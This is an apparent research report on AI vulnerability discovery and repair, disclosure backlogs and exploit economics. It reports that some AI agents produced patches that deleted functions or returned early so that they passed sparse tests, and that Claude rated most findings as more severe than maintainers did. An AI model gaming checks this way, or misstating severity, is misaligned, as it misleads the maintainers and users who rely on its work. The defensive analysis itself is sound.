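Trail of Bits and 1Password both have interests in the dispute. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes its partnership with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticizes two patches from that project. Hussain notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that all the paper's authors had come directly from Trail of Bits. Hussain, also a former Trail of Bits employee, objects that the paper calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

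Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often AI patches work in general. The 26% applies to six difficult repairs attempted with instructions that were sometimes wrong, and the 86% is an upper limit. The benchmarks in the previous table are a better guide because they cover many more flaws.

1Password put the average cost of an attempt at $2.11 for GPT-5.5 and $2.81 for Claude. At a success rate of 26%, a clean fix would cost about $8 to $11, plus the cost of telling it apart from the failures. The company says that confirming a fix is difficult and that its figures leave this work out.

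### Ways to catch a wrong patch

An expert can work out the cause of a crash and judge whether a patch removes that cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this kind of review as usually reliable but too slow for the number of flaws awaiting repair. Automatic checks are faster, but each one catches only certain mistakes.

Most projects have regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that the program still works. These tests can catch a patch that breaks a feature only if somebody thought to test the behaviour it breaks. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *PATCHISLAND* that some agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or returned from it early. Such patches often passed in projects with few tests.

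An engineer can fuzz the patched program to see whether the flaw is still reachable. Ordinary fuzzing spreads its tests across the program, while variant search starts from the known crashing input and tries others that follow nearly the same path. When Shen and colleagues ran each method for ten minutes, variant search typically found 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and ordinary fuzzing found four. They then ran these inputs on Codex's patches, and the share of patches that passed fell from 97.2% to 81.7%.

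In the name-length example, a variant search would soon try a 254-byte name and expose the patch that rejects only 255-byte names. But fuzzing for crashes would never expose the patch that rejects every name over 100 bytes, because that program never crashes.

To catch changes in behaviour, an engineer can run the old and new versions of the program on the same harmless inputs and compare the outputs. A 150-byte name would then reveal the unnecessary limit. Shen and colleagues compared each agent's patch with a version they had repaired by hand. Without this comparison, the agents' average success rate would have appeared 8.1 points higher. The researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and all were wrong.

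Outside a benchmark, nobody has a correctly repaired version to compare a patch with. The old program can be used instead, but sometimes a correct patch has to change the output, as in mruby, where the old program could return wrong answers. Even a comparison with the official fix can be inconclusive. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 plausible patches for ordinary software bugs. The developers' full test suites showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated comparisons flagged 260, including 215 that the full test suites had missed. But when reviewers looked at 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

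**Review by another model.** Team Atlanta gave a model several plausible patches for the same flaw and asked it to choose the best. With almost any number of candidates, the model's choices were correct more often than the patches of any single agent. Three candidates gave most of the benefit. The team thinks comparing patches side by side helps because a clean repair stands out from one that only hides the crash.

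A model judging a single patch can easily miss a mistake, as the graders did with Copy Fail. If the model that wrote the patch misunderstood the code, a similar model may misunderstand it too. When 1Password asked for comment, Anthropic recommended that verification rely on running the program rather than inspecting the patch, and that experts make the final decision for now.

### How many wrong patches get through?

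Suppose that agents write 1,000 plausible patches and 40% of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong patches and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. It accepts 80 wrong patches and 570 correct ones, so about 12% of the accepted patches are wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of patches that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong patches that the check catches, and *f* the share of correct patches that it rejects, then

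share of accepted patches that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

Another check that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would leave 16 wrong patches among about 558, or 3%. But wrong patches that survive one check are often hard to catch. If the new check caught only 20% of them, 64 would remain among about 606, or 11%. It is therefore better to combine checks that look for different faults, such as a variant search and a comparison of outputs, than to have two similar models review the patch.

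PatchBench gives a rough idea of how many wrong patches a strong combination of checks can catch. Codex wrote 207 patches that stopped the original crash, and 126 of them passed all the automatic checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed the accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1%, or about nine, left part of the flaw in place. If the 81 rejected patches were all wrong, the checks caught 81 of about 90 wrong patches, or 90%. Ordinary projects would probably catch fewer, because they don't have a hand-repaired version for comparison.

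A 7% error rate would still matter at the current scale of bug-finding. Patching all 37,966 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had reported by November 2026 would produce about 2,700 wrong patches. The Northwestern researchers call a patch that only hides a crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people then think the problem is solved. That seems too strong for a flaw attackers already exploit, since even a narrow patch stops the attack they are using. The researchers are probably right about a flaw that only the maintainers know about, because nobody has a reason to look at the code again once the report is closed.

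### Proving that a patch works

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. For the name-length code, the statement to prove could be that the copy stays inside the buffer for every value of `name_len` from 0 to 255. The patch that rejects only 255 doesn't meet this condition, because the program reserves no memory when the length is 252.

However, the patch that rejects all names over 100 bytes satisfies the statement, and so does one that deletes the copy. To rule them out, the engineer also has to prove a second statement, that the new code stores the same header and name as the old code for every length the old code handled safely (0 to 251). Storing `total` in a larger type satisfies both statements. So does a patch that rejects names of 252 bytes or more, because neither statement covers what the program should do with those names. If users should be able to enter a 255-byte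 name, the maintainers have to add that to the specification.

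## Do fixes reach users as fast as bugs are found?

Even a correct patch protects nobody until maintainers release it and users install it. Before that, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately, and the maintainers have to find time to write or review a fix. Language models have made the search for flaws much faster, but people still do most of the later work.

The best public record of these steps comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has shared Mythos Preview with selected organizations since April 2026. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Most of the repair work is not public. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. But Anthropic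 also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results.

### From candidate to released fix

Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
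| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The first limit is human review. Six security firms try to reproduce each candidate bug, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says this work limits how fast the later steps can go. Confirmed flaws may also have to wait, because Anthropic and the firms haven't had the capacity to report them all. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 1,862 had gone through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, partly because some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and some of those reports may be false alarms.

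The next limit is the maintainers' time. They had replied to 71% of the reports but released fixes for only 12%. The November totals, compared with earlier ones, show how the backlog grew. The number of reports in the September row is approximate because the row combines the dashboard's count of patches with entries in Anthropic's public ledger, as given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

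| Date in 2026 | Reported | Patched | Share patched | Reported but unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 18% | about 1,900 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched reports almost tripled. Until early September, Anthropic sent maintainers about 45 reports a week, and they released about 21 fixes a week. Over the next eight weeks, reports increased eightfold to about 350 a week, while fixes rose only to about 26.

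One reply is that patches naturally lag behind reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this point in May, when most reports were still well within the 90 days Anthropic then allowed for a fix. It also said serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only bugs already patched, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

The lag explains part of the low figure for November, since more than half of the reports were less than two months old. But every report sent by 22 May was more than 100 days old by early September. Even if all 421 patches released by then were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 26% of them.

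Some of the rest may never need a fix. Nobody had independently checked 1,129 of the 1,596 early reports, and maintainers can reasonably decline to fix a real bug in code that attackers can't reach. The backlog of dangerous flaws is therefore smaller than 4,458, but the public totals don't show by how much.

Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects usually can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects' usual dependence on volunteers and private reporting procedures. The customers' bugs may also have been easier to fix, but the speed suggests that writing patches is no longer the main obstacle.

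### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's record, while the dashboard shows 629. The dashboard total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck's figure comes from the ledger, which lists the status of each finding. Cornelißen explains that only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" there.

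The ledger and the dashboard show very different trends in fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes to the ledger between 8 September and 2 November. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who wrote both analyses, noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. If so, the ledger is a poor basis for his later claim that fixes have stalled.

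Garrity's criticism of the delays is stronger. In June, he estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates at its pace then. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw first, and he had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in those eight weeks. Some duplicates may have other causes, such as two of Anthropic's own agents finding the same bug. Still, a long queue wastes work and gives attackers, as well as other researchers, time to find the same flaws.

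Claude also exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Severity ratings are supposed to help maintainers decide what to fix first, but if nine in ten reports are rated critical or high, maintainers have to do the sorting themselves.

### The maintainers' workload

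Popular open-source projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and less popular ones about one a month, according to Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He said some projects now get hundreds at once. Many of the senders can't answer follow-up questions because an AI agent found the supposed flaw and they don't understand it.

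A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick says it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours, or up to five weeks of full-time work, before work on any fixes began. Many maintainers do this work unpaid, in their spare time.

Much of that time can go on reports that lead to no important fix, as the download tool curl shows. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were awaiting a decision. Curl has had unusually thorough reviews, so other projects may get more out of such reports.

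Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This spares the maintainers the work of handling the reports in private, but it also lets attackers read them.

Some maintainers have taken a break. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from 17 September to 6 October, after a summer break at curl. Its staff still watched for emergencies, but there were none. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software and that the break was meant to make the effort sustainable. The foundation still published 34 vulnerabilities that September, its highest monthly total, even though the pause covered almost half the month.

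### The MDASH pilot

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, and its owner, Microsoft, tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. In their pilot of Microsoft's bug-finding system, Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched for flaws in AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which together have more than 20 billion downloads a month. GitHub's security researchers removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a specific repair before anyone contacted the project.

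The manual checks took about two days per project. That is roughly an hour per report if one person did them, or closer to seven hours if all seven researchers worked full-time. Microsoft's staff did work that would otherwise have fallen to the maintainers.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached a released version. Anthropic's count of 629 includes only released fixes, so its 12% should be compared with the 14% of flaws whose fixes were released, not the 56% that were fixed. The MDASH reports may be newer on average, which would make the 14% more impressive. Even so, checked reports with suggested repairs seem to have helped maintainers write fixes much more than release them.

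### Fixes that never reach users

Developers usually fix a flaw first on a project's main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version. Most users run an earlier release. To protect them, the maintainers have to copy the fix into each release they still support (backporting) and publish an update.

Maintainers often forget to backport security fixes. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, says he found thousands of fixes that were on the main branch but missing from the latest release, including fixes for serious vulnerabilities in well-known projects. In most cases, the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some maintainers had never automated it, and others had tools that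 they didn't use or that didn't work.

A missing backport is worse than an ordinary unpatched bug because the fix is already public. The note attached to the change often includes a security advisory number. Nisimi found his most serious cases by searching for these numbers, and an attacker can do the same.

Users also have to install the update. Orca Security reports that 46.2% of organizations remain exposed to Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j, years after its disclosure. Orca sells products that look for such problems, and its customers may not be typical. Log4Shell got far more publicity than most flaws, so slow installation can't be due only to people not hearing about the fix.

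### Why secrecy buys less time

Researchers normally report a flaw to the maintainers privately and agree to keep the details secret until a deadline. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix.

The extra 30 days made sense when attackers needed a long time to work out a flaw from its patch. Suppose the maintainers of `store_name`, the function from the first section, publish this change:

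```c
    if (n > sizeof buf)
        return;
```

Anyone who compares the new version with the old one can see that names longer than 16 bytes overflow the buffer, and can use this to attack people who haven't updated. In a large program, understanding what a patch fixes and building an attack takes more work, but language models can now do much of it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that assuming no delay between a patch and an attack is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. She argues that keeping a bug's details secret after the patch is out no longer achieves much and can make users feel safer than they are.

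An attacker who hears only a rumour that one part of a program has a serious flaw can have a model search just that part, much as Google's researchers gave Big Sleep a recent code change to start from.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also less reliable, because other people with similar models may find it. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. In November 2026 it replaced its 90-plus-30-day disclosure policy. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others.

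*AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the rest of Anthropic's terms, which apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will ask an outside coordinator to step in. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the technical details, which is still a month longer than Silvanovich's argument would justify. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards, which take longer to change.

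The new deadlines put pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Some asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had fixed at most a quarter of the flaws in the early reports after 100 days, so at a similar pace most flaws would still be unpatched after 30. Publishing unpatched flaws would give attackers instructions, but if Anthropic keeps extending the deadline, maintainers will take it less seriously. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic hadn't published despite its 90-day deadline. Anthropic has now given maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue serious flaws, and plans to begin publishing the unfixed ones in January.

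### The emergency patches of October 2026

Gascón lists three security emergencies from a single week in October 2026. Two were flaws, nicknamed php2shell and node2shell, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The third was that the keys of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites, could be recovered. The week ended with "a lot of people patching everything at once". Website owners may rush to install one emergency fix, but they can't do that for hundreds of fixes a month.

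### What would relieve the bottleneck

Maintainers would save time if every report came with a tested patch. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* describes an earlier project whose tool wrote patches for many of the bugs it reported, and says maintainers valued the fixes highly. But since at least a fifth of AI patches that pass basic tests are wrong, a maintainer still has to review each one. The sender can make the review easier by including an input that triggers the flaw, a regression test, and a comparison of the program's behaviour before and after the patch. The sender could also prepare the backports, so maintainers would only have to approve them.

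Money would help too. Resolving all 4,458 unpatched reports would cost about $3.6 million, assuming each took eight hours at $100 an hour. That is a small sum for the companies that build the models. Finding people who know the code well enough would be harder, since some projects have only one or two. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a programme of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. GitHub also runs a security fund for open-source projects, and GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* found that their maintainers needed training, tools and expert support.

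Automatic updates would shorten the last step, but they would also install malicious releases as quickly as real fixes. Attackers sometimes take over a project and publish such a release. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* finds that half of organizations use some third-party libraries within a day of their release, and warns that this can make them less secure overall. GitHub (2026) now delays its automatic requests for routine version updates by three days to give people time to notice a bad release. It is probably best to install security fixes at once and let other updates wait. This requires maintainers to label security fixes clearly, but some release them without any advisory.

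Finally, maintainers need some control over how many reports they receive. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that searches a project only when its maintainers ask, and leaves them to sort through the findings themselves. This suits projects with staff to spare, and others can decline or ask for a few checked reports at a time. A project that limits reports leaves some flaws unfixed for longer, and attackers can search for them without its consent. But sending more reports than maintainers can read doesn't get those flaws fixed any sooner, and it may make the few that matter most harder to find.

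## Does finding and fixing bugs raise the cost of an attack?

Fixing a bug makes attacks harder only if some attacker has already found it or would soon have done so. A count of fixed bugs doesn't show how many of them meet that condition. A project that fixes 500 flaws may have removed nearly everything an attacker could use, or it may have removed 500 out of 50,000 and left plenty for an attacker who often needs only one.

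More informative measures are how long attackers' secret flaws stay secret, how often two parties independently find the same flaw (a collision), and how much an exploit costs. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. If patching works, flaws should stay secret for less time, collisions should become more common, and prices should rise. But people who hold secret flaws rarely publish records of them, so there is little evidence on any of the three.

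### How long secret flaws last

The best data on how long vulnerabilities stay secret come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A private group of vulnerability researchers gave them records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, a collection that Ablon and Bogart think resembles what a sophisticated government might hold.

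An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average from the day the group found the flaw until the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. The flaws had been in the code even longer, because these lifetimes start at discovery. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so the average is a statistical estimate, and the true value probably lies between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

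The collision rate is the share of the group's stock that other people found and disclosed in a given period. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days, and the rate over all 14 years was 40%. The yearly median may make a stockpile look safer than it is. If exploits died at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of them each year, more than twice that median. The yearly collision rate varied widely, which may explain part of the difference.

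Nothing about a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted how long it would last. However, exploits that the group bought from outsiders survived only 1.4 years on average. The group usually turned a flaw into a working exploit quickly, in a median of 22 days. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Before AI, then, fixing bugs had not made secret flaws rare enough to stop such attackers.

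### How often two parties find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found collisions to be much more common. In *Taking Stock*, they looked at four open-source projects and counted how often at least two parties reported the same serious flaw.

| Software | Years | Flaws examined | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
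| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The estimates differ most over short periods. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with less than 1% over 90 days in the RAND data.

The two studies looked at different groups of bug finders. Herr and colleagues compared parties who all reported flaws to the developers, often for similar rewards and with similar tools, and one of those parties could be Google's own fuzzing system. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group's exploits with flaws that became public. They suggest that such private groups look for different flaws and use different methods, since fuzzing often finds different bugs from those a person finds by reading the code. Easy flaws are also more likely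 to be reported more than once. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

Counting duplicates is also difficult. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included repeated reports from Google's automated tools. Some duplicates are also missing from the records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later discoveries go uncounted.

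The RAND rate probably fits a skilled agency's stockpile better, although it comes from a single group. The higher rates better fit flaws that anyone with common tools can find. As attackers and defenders come to use the same language models, more flaws may become findable with common tools.

### What brokers offer for exploits

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mainly to governments. Their advertised prices have risen sharply. In 2012, *Forbes* reported prices of $60,000 to $120,000 for a Windows exploit, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). By 2016, the top offer for any exploit was $1.5 million. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, reported that in 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a complete Android exploit and cut its offer for an iPhone exploit to $2 million.

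Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai, later offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits, $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome (Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*). An article by ForkLog, online in May 2026, listed the same phone offers. The Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised $20 million.

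AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues from these prices that valuable flaws are still scarce. If AI were making them common, prices should have fallen. AISLE sells AI bug-finding, so it benefits if people believe that valuable flaws remain hard to find, but the reasoning is sensible, though limited.

Brokers' advertised prices can differ from what they actually pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers usually pay 30–70% of their advertised maximum, so a $7 million offer would bring the seller between $2.1 million and $4.9 million. Actual prices can also be higher than the list. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage in which one research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive told TechCrunch that his rivals were probably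 paying more than they advertised. Lists also go out of date, so Crowdfense's offers may be unchanged only because nobody updated them.

Even accurate prices would be hard to interpret, because they can rise when richer buyers enter the market. ForkLog attributes the increase partly to such buyers and partly to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shorten an exploit's useful life. The effect of faster updates suggests that patching raises the cost of an attack. But these prices are for exploits of the best-defended consumer products, so they are weak evidence about the cost of attacking an image library maintained by three volunteers.

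### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers were arguing about the value of patching long before AI could do it. Dan Geer, a prominent researcher, said that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no noticeable difference if it has six thousand. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* recounts that Geer believed vulnerabilities were "scarce enough" for a buyer to corner the world market in them.

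In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws helped at all. Each published fix shows attackers a flaw they can use on machines without the update. Perhaps nobody else would ever have found that flaw if the researcher hadn't reported it.

Let *C*_pub be the damage from attacks after a flaw becomes public, *C*_priv the extra damage if attackers find it first and use it secretly, and *p* the chance that they will find it. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

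*p* (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub

Suppose public attacks would do $100 million of damage and secret ones another $20 million. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 100/120, or 83%. If users installed updates so quickly that public attacks did only $10 million of damage, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Rescorla thought *p* was small. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should have found fewer in a given version of a program as it aged. He looked for such a decline in 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and found no convincing sign of one in most of the data. If the supply is practically endless, two people will seldom find the same flaw. Even by his most optimistic estimate, finding half of the flaws took about two and a half years.

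Ozment and Schechter suspected that the database was at fault, because it often omitted old versions that a flaw affected. For *Milk or Wine*, they instead traced 140 vulnerabilities through OpenBSD's source code history to see when each one entered the code. Of these, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and only 28 in the second half. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42.

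This is good evidence that the supply of bugs can shrink, at least in a project whose developers care a lot about security. But the study had no way to measure how hard people were looking, and reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in the old code.

A later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed OpenBSD until 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both had become more secure. Yet in 2026 Mythos Preview found 271 more security bugs in Firefox. The decline that the study measured may have been real, but it reflected the tools of the time, and a better search method can still find many vulnerabilities when an older one finds few.

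Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Enough work can make flaws rare in a particular program, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but there is far more code elsewhere, and developers keep adding flaws to it. An attacker who can choose among many programs can avoid the well-defended ones.

The RAND collision rate doesn't show whether fixing bugs makes attacks harder, because a low rate could mean either that flaws are so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or that each flaw is so hard to find that few people succeed. In the first case, fixing one flaw barely affects an attacker, who can easily find another, but in the second the attacker may need months to find a replacement.

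### How much of an attacker's stock survives?

A simple model shows how thorough defenders have to be. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and an attacker secretly holds *k* of them. Defenders don't know which ones, and fix a random share *f* of all the flaws. Each flaw the attacker holds has a chance *f* of being among those fixed, so the chance that the attacker loses all of them is about *f*ᵏ. The chance that at least one survives is

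1 − *f*ᵏ

If defenders fix 90% of the flaws and the attacker holds ten, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Flaws the attacker holds | Defenders fix 50% | Defenders fix 90% | Defenders fix 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 39% |

The formula is accurate when *N* is much larger than *k*. In a program with only 20 flaws, an attacker who held 10 of them would have a 76% chance of keeping at least one after defenders fixed 18.

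To reduce the chance from 65% to 10%, defenders would have to fix 99% of the flaws instead of 90%. The last few fixes therefore matter most against an attacker who knows of many flaws, and the flaws they address are also the most expensive to find.

Patching still makes more work for this attacker. On average, it removes nine of the ten flaws, and replacements are harder to find because only a tenth as many flaws remain. If searching is random and developers add no new flaws, finding each replacement takes ten times as much work as before. An attacker starting from nothing faces the same tenfold increase.

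Fixing bugs helps defenders more when an attack needs several flaws at once. Breaking into a phone may take one flaw to enter the browser, another to escape its restrictions and a third to take control of the operating system. If the attacker has one of each and defenders fix 90% of every kind, the chance that all three remain is one in a thousand. If the attacker has ten of each, the chance that at least one of a given kind remains is about 65%, and the chance that the attack still works is 0.65³, or about 28%. The need for several working flaws helps explain why brokers offer millions for complete phone exploits.

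### When both sides use similar models

The formula assumes that defenders fix flaws at random. If attackers and defenders use similar language models, both will tend to find the same easy flaws first. The result then depends on which flaws the attacker has.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which current models find 800 easily and 200 only rarely. Defenders fix 792 of the easy flaws (99%) and 108 of the hard ones (54%), which is 90% overall, as before.

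| Attacker's ten flaws | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| Ten easy | 10% |
| Nine easy, one hard | 51% |
| Ten hard | 99.8% |

An attacker who relies on the same models as the defenders will probably lose every flaw they could have used. If even one flaw is hard to find, though, the attacker's odds return to about even, and patching hardly affects an attacker with an unusual method or a stronger model. Cheap AI patching should therefore protect better against ordinary criminals than against the best-equipped governments.

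Buyers of exploits also worry that others may soon find the flaws they buy. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) uses the term "half-day" for a flaw that is still secret but lies in code that AI systems are also searching. Margin Research expects AI companies to concentrate on the most popular software, so secret flaws there should lose value fastest.

All this assumes that defenders fix flaws before attackers use them. In the model, *f* must be the share of flaws fixed on the machines under attack, not the share found. If defenders' AI models find 95% of the attacker's flaws but maintainers have released fixes for only 12% of those, as with the flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026, *f* is about 11%, and an attacker with ten flaws will almost certainly have at least one left. During such a delay, attackers can use similar models to find flaws and can exploit them immediately.

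Rediscovery also changes Rescorla's calculation. If attackers are likely to find a flaw soon, keeping it secret protects users only briefly, so the case for reporting it is stronger than it was twenty years ago.

### Signs of collision in 2026

Several AI systems have found the same flaws. Garrity noted in June that AISLE found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified the faulty code behind four of six vulnerabilities fixed in one release of the networking program dnsmasq.

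Anthropic's ledger gives a rough estimate of the rate. It held 2,736 findings in early September, according to Garrity, and about 14,700 by early November. About 11% of the November total were marked as duplicates, which is close to the rate for Chrome before AI. The true rate could be lower if Anthropic's own agents produced some of the duplicates. It could also be much higher, because maintainers hadn't yet seen most of the findings and couldn't say which they already knew about.

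In most of these cases, different defenders independently found the same flaw. The cases show that similar tools find some of the same flaws, but not how many of those flaws attackers also knew about.

### Attacks in 2026

Attackers' behaviour is a more direct test. VulnCheck tracks when it first sees evidence that attackers have used a vulnerability listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the same period, so newly exploited flaws fell to 1.4% of newly published ones, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

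The percentage fell because researchers published many more flaws, most of which attackers ignored. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a similar pattern for serious flaws in the second quarter. The number published roughly doubled from a year earlier, while the number confirmed as exploited went from 45 to 40.

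Attacks that begin before a flaw is public are the best sign of whether patching is reducing attackers' stockpiles of secret flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 attackers used 28.96% of 884 newly exploited flaws on or before the day they were published. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23.43% of 495, or about 116 flaws, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. The small drop could easily be chance, and VulnCheck can count only detected attacks. So far, neither side seems to have gained a large advantage in zero-days.

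Attackers did become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication in the catalogue to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Developers may release a patch before or after the catalogue entry appears, so the time from patch to attack may differ. The median also covers only flaws that attackers eventually used. The trend began before Mythos Preview. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly published serious flaws under attack had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

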